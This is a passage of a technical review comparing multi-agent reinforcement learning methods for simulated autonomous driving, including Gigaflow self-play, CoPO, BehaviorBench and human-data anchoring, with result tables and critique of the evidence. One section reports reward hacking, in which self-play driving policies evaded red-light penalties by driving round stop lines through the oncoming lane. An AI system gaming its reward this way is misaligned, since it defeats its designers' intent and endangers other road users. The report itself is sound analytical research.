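| MAAC | 100 / 0 | 58 / 42 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 60 / 42 | 68 / 32 |
| MF-AC | 80 / 0 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 54 | 50 / 45 | 30 / 70 | 37 / 62 |
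| Networked fitted Q | 30 / 0 | 25 / 70 | 23 / 40 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 75 |
| CommNet | 96 / 0 | 45 / 46 | 70 / 30 | 65 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 50 |
| MADDPG | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 87 / 13 | 80 / 17 | 70 / 30 |

MADDPG had or tied for the highest completion rate in four of the six columns. At the busy intersection it completed 70% of trips, against 45% for PPO. Zhou and colleagues believe that extra information about the other cars reduced the uncertainty in each car's decisions. That explanation should apply at least as well to the double merge, their main example of a manoeuvre that needs coordination, but PPO completed 98% of trips there in traffic and MADDPG completed 80%.

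The paradigm explains little of the pattern. DQN and PPO are both independent learners, but in the busy double merge DQN completed 23% and PPO 98%. The three methods with central critics ranged from 30% to 80% there. As on MetaDrive, the underlying learning algorithm seems to matter more than whether the critic is central.

Networked fitted Q completed only 20% of trips in every scenario with traffic. DQN, the other Q-learning method, also did badly, so the exchange between neighbours may not be the cause. The method was also designed for different conditions from those in SMARTS, where the cars had only local observations and one program held all the rewards.

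### How much ten episodes can show

The paper doesn't state how many learning cars each episode held. It defines the rates as collisions or completed missions divided by episodes, but ten episodes with one mission each could produce only multiples of 10%. The 2% collision rate must therefore be calculated per car trip. One collision in 50 trips gives 2%, so each episode probably held about five cars or more.

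The outcomes of cars in the same episode are not independent, because a crash involves at least one other vehicle and can block those behind. This makes the 25-point gap between MADDPG's 70% and PPO's 45% less certain than a sample of 50 trips would suggest. If the trips were independent, the standard error would be about 6.5 points for MADDPG and 7 points for PPO. The gap would be 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, which chance would rarely produce. In the extreme case where all the cars in an episode have the same outcome, the effective sample is only ten, and the gap is 1.2 standard errors, which chance often produces.

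The truth lies somewhere between the two. The same calculation puts PPO's 18-point lead in the double merge at between 1.3 and 3 standard errors, so the evidence for PPO there is about as strong as the evidence for MADDPG at the intersection. PPO's 78-point lead over networked fitted Q in the double merge holds in both cases. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

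The paper also contradicts itself in places:

- In the double merge without background traffic, CommNet completes 25% of trips and collides in 70% according to the main text, but the appendix gives 45% and 46%.
- The description of the experiment counts networked fitted Q among the centralised training methods, while the appendix lists it under a paradigm of its own.
- The text says that all algorithms score higher without background traffic, but at the intersection PPO completed 7% of trips on empty roads and 45% in traffic.

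The last case looks like a failed training run. On the empty roads, 83% of PPO's cars neither crashed nor arrived, probably because they learned to wait. That figure makes independent learning look far worse than it does in the rest of the table.

### Own reward, neighbours' reward, everyone's reward

Several studies that changed the reward saw larger effects than those that changed the critic. CoPO gives each car a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of the cars within a fixed radius, itself included:

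mixed reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × neighbourhood average

The angle φ sets how much the neighbourhood's average reward counts towards a car's objective. At 0° only the car's own reward counts, at 90° only the neighbourhood average counts, and at −90° the car gains when the neighbourhood loses. Suppose a car loses 1 point by waiting and two neighbours gain 2 points each, so the neighbourhood average is (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Waiting is then worth −0.37 to the car at φ = 30°, 0 at 45° and 0.37 at 60°, so in this example the car gives way only if φ is above 45°.

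Peng and colleagues first trained cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, and success peaked at a particular angle. Searching for the best angle by hand is laborious, so CoPO learns it. The cars improve their policies on the mixed reward, and CoPO then shifts the distribution of angles to raise the average reward of all cars. Peng and colleagues also ran one of the cleaner tests in this literature, keeping PPO and changing only the reward. The table shows success rates in percent, from eight training runs each.

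| Reward each car maximises | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 71 | 60 | 83 | 72 | 61 |
| The neighbourhood average | 66 | 67 | 57 | 72 | 6 |
| The average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoPO's learned mixture | 74 | 79 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

Training on the average reward of all cars failed completely. With 40 cars on the road, one car's driving hardly changes the average, so the car can't learn which of its actions were good. COIN uses that average too, but each car also learns basic driving from its own reward.

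Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, found a similar effect on a motorway where automated cars merged among simulated human drivers. They trained one shared network with A2C, which lacks PPO's clipping, and compared a reward averaged over a car and its neighbours with a global reward averaged over all automated cars. Training with the global reward was slower but worked with up to four automated cars. It failed in the hardest setting, with four to six automated cars and three to five human drivers.

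Their main comparison is harder to interpret. It compares their method with three algorithms that all used the global reward, and with a conventional planner that optimises the cars' paths using a model of the traffic. The table gives collision rates in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, global reward | 2 | 8 | 52 |
| PPO, global reward | 0 | 2 | 34 |
| ACKTR (another actor-critic method), global reward | 8 | 12 | 18 |
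| Conventional planner | 3 | 3 | 40 |
| A2C, neighbours' reward | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| A2C, neighbours' reward and safety supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last method has a *safety supervisor*, which ranks the cars by urgency, predicts each one's path eight steps ahead (1.6 seconds), and replaces any action that would lead to a collision. In hard traffic, the neighbours' reward cut A2C's collision rate from 52% to 16% without the supervisor, and the supervisor removed the remaining 16 points. Part of the first drop may be because Chen and colleagues started training in hard traffic from policies that had learned in lighter traffic. In medium traffic, the two rewards produced nearly the same collision rate.

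*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses independent PPO rather than MAPPO because each simulated car has its own destination, and a shared reward would hide each car's contribution. This objection applies to the shared reward, not to MAPPO's central critic.

### More cars and more information

The reward experiments suggest that shared rewards fail as the number of learners grows. Critics and policies can also overfit to the number of cars in training. Zhang and colleagues tested their MetaDrive policies at the intersection with 6 to 36 cars, without retraining. COIN succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than 24 cars and 84% of the time with 36, while PPO with a central critic did worst overall. In Peng and colleagues' tests, independent PPO and the version with averaged neighbour states sometimes did worse on emptier roads than on crowded ones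 because they had adapted to dense traffic.

If central information were valuable in itself, a car that observed every vehicle should outperform one that observed only its surroundings. Yan, König and Burgard (2024) tested this in SUMO in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*. They used RLlib's ordinary PPO and represented the whole road as one state, a list of vehicles with empty slots masked. One network produced an action for every automated car near the bottleneck, and the critic used attention over all vehicles. The design handles cars that come and go, and it required a custom network but no multi-agent algorithm.

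In one version, each car observed only vehicles within 100 metres. In the other, each car observed everything, and the cars could also exchange information inside the network. Both versions used the same critic. The table shows the percentage of incoming vehicles that got through when 40% were automated, averaged over five training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Bottleneck and vehicles per hour | No control | Local observation | Full observation | Signal control |
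|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way intersection, 2,000 | 65.5 | 77.9 | 72.9 | 92.7 |
| Four-way intersection, 2,000 | 67.2 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 84.9 |
| Lane drop, 2,500 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| On-ramp, 4,000 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 89.7 | not tested |

Full observation brought no clear gain over local observation, and at the three-way intersection its result was five points worse. Yan and colleagues suspect that distant vehicles made learning harder and supplied little useful information. They also chose the training settings to suit the full-observation version, which makes the result for local observation more convincing. The signal controllers did best at both intersections, but their figures there assume that 80% of vehicles are automated.

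More automated cars did not always help either. At the lane drop, with a view of only 50 metres and 2,000 vehicles an hour, throughput fell from 93% when 5% of vehicles were automated to 82% when 80% were. Up to 16 automated cars can be active there at once, each with six possible actions, giving about 2.8 trillion joint actions. Sharing parameters reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. The study includes no direct comparison with MAPPO or independent PPO, so it compares amounts of information rather than the standard algorithms.

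### Drivers from outside the training group

In most of the MetaDrive tests, every car ran the same policy it had trained with. *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied the other drivers instead. In its scenario, two cars meet on a narrow road with obstacles, and one has to pull aside. The team trained background drivers with six degrees of selfishness, from maximizing only the other car's reward to maximizing only their own, and tested each method against all six.

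Here is each method's average success rate in percent over the six styles:

| Road | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Mean-field PPO | Trained among varied drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 45 | 71 | 33 | 86 |
| Middle | 27 | 52 | 12 | 62 |
| Hardest | 13 | 13 | 48 | 53 |

MAPPO beat independent PPO on the two easier roads, the clearest advantage for a plain central critic in any of these traffic tests. On the hardest road the two were equal, and mean-field PPO, the weakest method on the other roads, did far better than both. Success rates also varied widely around the averages. On the easiest road, independent PPO succeeded 2% of the time against the second most selfish drivers and 98% of the time against the most selfish, while MAPPO's success rate ranged from 33% to 99%.

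Fixed conventions would produce swings like these. Liu and colleagues observed that the standard methods settled into a convention where the car on the left pushed through and the car on the right gave way. When the car on the right was also aggressive, the two crashed. A central critic does not prevent this. The policy in the last column was less brittle because it had trained among drivers of different styles, but the test used the same styles, so its lead partly reflects familiarity.

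Background vehicles that follow fixed rules instead reduce non-stationarity. A critic like MADDPG's receives the actions of the learning cars but not the next moves of the rule-followers. As the share of rule-following traffic rises, the problem that central critics address should shrink, and so should their advantage. The SMARTS results are not a good test of this. Adding traffic narrowed MADDPG's lead over PPO at the intersection, but only because PPO had failed on the empty road. In the two-way scenario, adding traffic turned a tie into a 12-point lead for MADDPG.

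### Tuning, labels and training time

Every new method in these studies beat the baselines its authors chose. New methods are sometimes better, but authors also know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it. CoPO is a rare case with a later check, because Zhang and colleagues reran it five years later with the original code and settings.

| CoPO's lead over independent PPO | Original study | Rerun |
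|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Roundabout | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Bottleneck | 7.3 points | −0.9 points |

Most of the change at the intersection came from independent PPO, which rose from 60% to 70%. At the bottleneck, CoPO fell from 80% to 71%. The cause could be a newer version of the simulator, a detail of the set-up or chance variation between random seeds. Whatever the cause, the results shifted by more than they did when a central critic was added to PPO in the same three scenes.

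Papers also use the same name for different algorithms. Chen and colleagues use "MAPPO" for PPO with a shared network and a shared reward but no central critic. The independent PPO in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* uses a global observation that all the cars share, so its policy receives more information than a MAPPO policy normally does. Counts of wins for "MAPPO" and "IPPO" across papers therefore combine results from different algorithms.

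Training length may also favour some methods over others. The MetaDrive studies trained for about a million steps, and Chen and colleagues trained for two million. Peng and colleagues equate their million steps to 55 hours of traffic, or more than 2,000 hours of driving counting each car separately. A short run puts PPO at a disadvantage to methods that reuse old data, so a longer run could change its place in all of these tables.

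## One shared policy trained at very large scale

The MetaDrive comparisons stopped after about a million simulator steps, too few to show what independent PPO can do with far more training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator and training program from Apple that gave the algorithm roughly 25,000 times as much experience, counting each car's steps separately. One shared policy drives every road user and learns only from encounters with copies of itself. The cars exchanged no messages, pooled no rewards and learned nothing from recordings of human drivers, yet the policy beat specialised planners on three driving benchmarks. Work published in 2026 tested how such policies drive among unfamiliar drivers, with less favourable results.

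### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with 1 to 150 road users placed randomly on a road map. Each agent receives a random destination and up to three waypoints along the way. Merges and junction scenes need no scripting because dense traffic produces them. Every 0.3 seconds, each agent picks one of 12 actions, each of which combines one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration.

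The policy observes the agent's own state, the nearby road and traffic lights, and up to 20 other agents within 200 metres. For each neighbour it receives position, direction, speed and size, but not acceleration or destination. A small subnetwork turns each neighbour into a list of numbers, and the policy keeps the largest value at each position across all the lists. If three neighbours become (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the result is (0.7, 0.9). The result has the same length regardless of the number or order of neighbours, which suits traffic where cars come and go.

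The same network drives cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent's size and handling vary at random and are part of its observation. In one test, a compact vehicle made a U-turn where a larger one made a three-point turn.

Driving styles also vary between agents. Each agent's reward adds up terms for reaching goals, colliding, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane keeping, running red lights and a few other things. The program randomly draws most of the weights for each agent in each episode and gives them to the agent as an input. Each waypoint earns 1 point, and a crash at 10 metres per second loses 1 point if the agent's collision weight is 0 and 4 points if it is 3. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic.

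No agent observes another's weights, so a careful driver has to allow for a neighbour that may not brake. The program also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to observe other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at arbitrary moments. It leaves these agents' own records out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with such drivers without learning to imitate them.

The hidden weights also help break the tie when two identical cars reach the same gap, because an impatient car can now go while a cautious one yields. But neither car can see the other's weights, so two impatient cars can still collide unless each watches how the other moves.

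### What the critic receives

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy with a version of PPO derived from the code of Stable Baselines, a single-agent library. The actor and the critic are separate but nearly identical networks of about 3 million parameters each. The paper describes no critic input that covers the whole scene, so the critic apparently works from one agent's view. It also receives that agent's reward weights, because the expected return depends on them.

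This is independent PPO with shared parameters, in the terms used for the StarCraft experiments. Each agent maximises its own reward rather than a team reward or a neighbourhood average.

Gigaflow's main change to PPO is to discard every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest advantage. Most driving is routine, and once the critic predicts it well, the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from them. Discarding these steps, about 80% of the data, raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter runs without the filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

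When an episode hits its time limit, the program also adds the critic's estimate of the remaining return, which avoids the false "done" that taught car B not to wait at the junction. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward one minute away keeps 82% of its weight, compared with 13% at 0.99.

### A trillion steps in ten days

A full training run covers more than a trillion agent steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres and 9,500 years of driving. It takes just under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs and costs less than $8,000, based on the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres.

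Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at several stages on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes into one. The same policy drove all the cars.

| Steps of training | What happened at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Only cars on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Cars began to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed |
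| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes got through |
| 100 billion | All cars got through without incident |

The policy needed a trillion steps to master a harder scene, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The MetaDrive studies trained for a million simulator steps with up to 40 cars, or at most about 40 million car-steps, fewer than in the first row of the table. Step counts from different simulators are only loosely comparable, and Gigaflow probably learns less from each step because its batches are very large. Still, the earlier tables may have ranked the algorithms when all of them were early in training.

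The team then ran the finished policy, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. CARLA tests driving on routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards. nuPlan starts from short scenes recorded in four cities, and Waymax starts from short recorded scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
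| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

All scores are out of 100. The team made its own formula for the Waymax score because Waymax has no overall score. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so those roads were not entirely new to it, but it had not seen the nuPlan or Waymax maps before.

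The claim that the policy drives well among human drivers needs qualification. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles started from positions in recorded traffic, but then followed lanes or recorded paths at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model, as in the Tennessee simulations.

In a separate simulated test, 50 copies of the policy drove together and averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Gigaflow's count is stricter because it includes every contact and every departure from the road. But the cars met only copies of themselves, all set to a cautious style and given accurate information about their neighbours. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads.

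### What remains of the 2020 argument

In Gigaflow, millions of agents learned at once, each from its own observations and its own reward, using an algorithm from a single-agent library. The environment was as non-stationary as any in this field, and the cars still learned to merge. Zhou and colleagues had expected non-stationarity to hinder an agent learning on its own, and concluded that driving research needed libraries whose algorithms share information between cars. After Gigaflow, it is hard to defend the claim that single-agent algorithms are inadequate for this kind of driving.

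The amount of data may be part of the reason. With about 75 agents per world on average and 128 steps per round, Gigaflow gathers roughly 370 million steps before each round of updates, so a full run has only about 2,700 rounds. Every driver's policy stays fixed within a round, so each update uses a very large sample of the other drivers' current behavior, and PPO's clipping limits how far that behavior changes before the next update.

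The result doesn't show that central critics are useless, because the team did not train a version with one. Such a version might have reached the same level with less experience. That saving would matter little to a company that can train for under $8,000, but more to a laboratory with one GPU. Gigaflow also supports the other half of the 2020 argument, that cars should learn among other learning cars. Its developers had to write a fast simulator with many learners and a training loop that tracked each learner's records correctly.

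Full sharing performs worse when road users differ a great deal. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trained without human demonstrations, but gave vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different physics, rewards and output layers on top of shared early layers. On a Waymo benchmark that scores how closely simulated behaviour matches recorded behaviour, this design got 0.631, a version with one design for all three types got 0.604, and Gigaflow got 0.619. Gigaflow's pedestrians followed a script in that test, so the two versions of SHRED give a cleaner comparison.

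### An attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, wanted a self-play policy for a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they followed Gigaflow's recipe with the PufferDrive simulator. They trained two networks, one that resembles Gigaflow's with a memory added and one that is a Transformer.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu, network with memory | Tartu, Transformer |
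|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Training map | 8 CARLA maps, 136 km of lanes | Tartu, 436 km of lanes | Tartu, 436 km of lanes |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Hardware, for about 10 days | 8 GPUs | 1 newer GPU | 1 newer GPU |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 score | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Share of route completed | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| Rate of collisions with vehicles | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
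| Rate of red-light violations | 0.01 | 1.18 | 2.20 |

The CARLA score multiplies the completed share of each route by a penalty for infractions. The Transformer completed most of its routes but lost most of its points to traffic violations.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations to find out why. They estimate that about 84% came from a mismatch between the training rules and CARLA's. In training, a car was penalised if it touched the stop line during a red light. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. The stop lines covered only the lane that enters the junction, so the cars drove round them through the oncoming lane.

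Stop signs posed a similar problem. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from give-way signs, so the team gave no reward for stopping. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it drove on and created a danger.

The cars also left the route in 45% of the scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint. They got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. Some got stuck in tight turns unlike those in the training map. Others tried to pass a vehicle while another came towards them, and both cars braked and never moved again.

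The study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the map, the network, the reward or the amount of training, because all of them changed together. Network size may matter little, since larger models hardly helped in the team's early trials. More experience alone doesn't explain the results, because the network with memory had 11 times as much experience as the Transformer and completed fewer routes.

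The Transformer collided about as often as Gigaflow across the three sets of CARLA routes. The Transformer's low CARLA score therefore suggests that agents trained by self-play learn only what the reward and the map contain, and is weak evidence that PPO with shared parameters can't handle other cars. On Waymax, where the score covers progress, collisions and leaving the road, the Transformer scored 96, the other network 94 and Gigaflow 99.

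### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

The Tartu cars had not encountered CARLA's vehicles in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that directly measures how well a planner drives among unfamiliar vehicles. It runs in PufferDrive and repeats 1,000 highly interactive scenes from the Waymo recordings with different kinds of drivers in the surrounding cars. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort, lane alignment and keeping to the centre of the lane.

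The table gives average scores for four planners. PDM is a rule-based planner that assumes every other vehicle will hold its speed, tries 15 versions of its own plan and picks the best. SMART is a network that learned to imitate human drivers from the Waymo recordings.

| Planner | Among PPO cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained by self-play | 59 | 45 | 37 |
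| PDM | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Simple car-following rule | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| SMART | 34 | 28 | 38 |

PPO beat PDM by a wide margin in the first two columns, which supports the view that interaction is a multi-agent problem. PDM can't change lanes or negotiate, and it failed badly on these scenes. But on nuPlan's mostly routine scenes, PDM scored 92 and PPO scored 67. PDM treats its neighbours as moving obstacles and still comes within two points of Gigaflow there, so nuPlan measures little of what self-play is supposed to teach.

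Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. PPO's fall from 59 to 45, or 24%, is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the rule-based planners also fell, PDM by 18% and the simple rule by 27%. PPO cars probably make room for everybody. Replayed drivers are also harder to drive among because they follow their recorded paths and never brake to let someone in.

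The collision figures are more convincing. The policy's at-fault collision rate among PPO cars stayed near zero at every checkpoint up to 100 billion steps. Among rule-based cars, it was about ten times as high and did not decline steadily. A second policy, trained with a more detailed reward, had the same problem, but worse. SMART also fits the pattern, as it scored highest when driving among the human drivers it had learned to imitate.

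The policies in this test lacked Gigaflow's randomised reward weights, which Distelzweig and colleagues credit with narrowing the gap, and they trained for a tenth as long. The benchmark therefore does not directly measure Gigaflow's policy.

### Two good outcomes and no way to choose

The merge game shows why practice with copies need not carry over. Self-play rewards a policy equally for settling on either of the game's two good outcomes, A first or B first. Suppose one population of cars learns that the car on the left goes first, and another learns that the car on the right does. Within each population, no cars crash and every car averages 3.

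When a left-goes car meets a right-goes car, both go if the left-goes car is on the left, and each loses 10. If it is on the right, both yield and earn nothing. Each car averages −5, far worse than the 0.5 it would average if both acted at random in the mixed equilibrium. A car that always yielded would average 1 against either population. If a share p of drivers follow a car's own convention, the car averages 3p − 5(1 − p), which beats always yielding only when p is above three quarters.

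Self-play does not correct this, because the encounters that would go wrong never happen in training. Every encounter follows the convention, so further training reinforces it. Purely competitive games such as chess are different, because a strategy that is safe against the best possible opponent is safe against any other. In the merge game, "go" is safe only if the other driver has learned to yield.

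The Tartu study found such a convention. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which two cars driven by the policy would collide if both kept their speed, one on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, and hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the order in only one scene. The cars had a reliable way of deciding who went first, but it was unrelated to the traffic code that human drivers in Tartu follow.

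Randomised reward weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. A car that meets both pushy and timid neighbours can't rely on a fixed order and has to watch how they move. However, the Tartu cars also had randomised weights, and all the variants still came from one network.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

If training can't choose between two equally good conventions, a small amount of human data might. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to copy human drivers from a small sample of Waymo recordings and then froze it. This *anchor* drives poorly alone. They then trained a new policy by self-play in PufferDrive, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

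total loss = PPO loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the anchor goes 20% of the time in some situation, a policy that goes 30% of the time has a divergence of 0.03, and one that goes 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.36. If both conventions earn the same reward, even a modest penalty can determine which one the cars adopt. The policy doesn't have to learn to drive from the recordings, which is probably why so few are enough.

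The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU and covered about 60 years of driving. The policies then drove in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers.

| Method | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
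| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third, but the cars left the road more often, and the share of scenes completed without any collision or departure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. The clearer gain was in crash severity, with the share of at-fault collisions involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour falling from 23% to 2%. The anchored cars also took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the unanchored cars, which discounting had trained to rush.

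Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies with ordinary single-agent training, using one learner among replayed drivers. Those policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, fewer than any self-play policy, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with one another. Like self-play, single-agent training produces policies that do best with the partners they trained with. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, since replayed cars sometimes cut in abruptly.

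### A reference model that observes the whole scene

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger anchor, a pretrained model that receives the whole scene and predicts what a human driver would do in each car's place. During self-play, each car receives a penalty for differing from these predictions and can earn a reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability. On the road, the car uses only its local observation. By Amato's broad definition this is centralised training with decentralised execution, though the central part is a model of human driving instead of a critic. The model also gives every car feedback at every step, so training does not have to divide credit for a shared outcome among the cars.

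On the Waymo measure of realism, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. However, SPACeR's policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulated 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for the imitation model. SHRED's scores come from a different evaluation, so these figures can't be used to rank it against SPACeR.

Even when the anchor was a small reference model that scored only 0.64, the resulting policy reached 0.73. This is consistent with the idea that the human data mainly select a convention. However, realism is a limited guide to safety because it measures similarity to recorded drivers. A car scores lower for a sensible alternative, such as driving straight on where the recorded car turned into a car park.

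### Rules and second attempts

Improving the BehaviorBench score requires neither kind of human data. Distelzweig and colleagues combined PPO with PDM, a rule-based planner that proposes 15 plans at each step. PPO takes over only if all 15 score zero. The program then simulates PPO's most probable actions for one second and picks the one with the best result. The rules therefore handle ordinary driving, and the learned policy handles situations such as a blocked lane or a tight merge.

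*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a policy already trained with randomised reward weights over 100 billion steps of self-play. On the interactive scenes, the policy's most common failure was running out of time, which happened in 23% of drives, compared with 4% for at-fault collisions. The car kept waiting for a gap, like the two cars that both yield.

Their method uses the critic's estimates to choose an earlier moment in a failed drive, then retries from there with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It accepts a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle does worse than in the original drive. It then repeats the accepted retry with new random numbers and, if that also succeeds, trains the normal driving style to copy it.

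| Planner on the interactive scenes | Among PPO cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain self-play | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| PPO with randomised weights | 67 | 49 | 56 |
| PPO combined with PDM | 74 | 57 | 52 |
| PPO with randomised weights and retries | 74 | 60 | 64 |

The combined planner improved in every column, but it still scored 17 points lower among rule-based cars than among PPO cars, so its advantage is better driving overall. Randomised weights halved the gap between PPO cars and replayed drivers, from 22 points to 11. Part of that reduction may come from a richer reward that included comfort and lane keeping, which the benchmark also scores.

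The policy with randomised weights scored 58.5 on average across the benchmark's eight kinds of traffic. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play raised the score to 58.7, whereas the same number with retries raised it to 66.6. A penalty for departing from human driving, which Wei and colleagues adapted from the method with the 30-minute sample, also gave a score of only 58.7. However, they applied it for the last 1% of training, when the policy's conventions had already formed.

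Setting the original policy's style input to aggressive did more than either, raising its score from 58.5 to 69.9 without any training, though at-fault collisions rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. The policy could already take the gap, but its normal setting made it wait. After training with retries, the policy scored 73.6 on the aggressive setting, with a collision rate of 1.9%.
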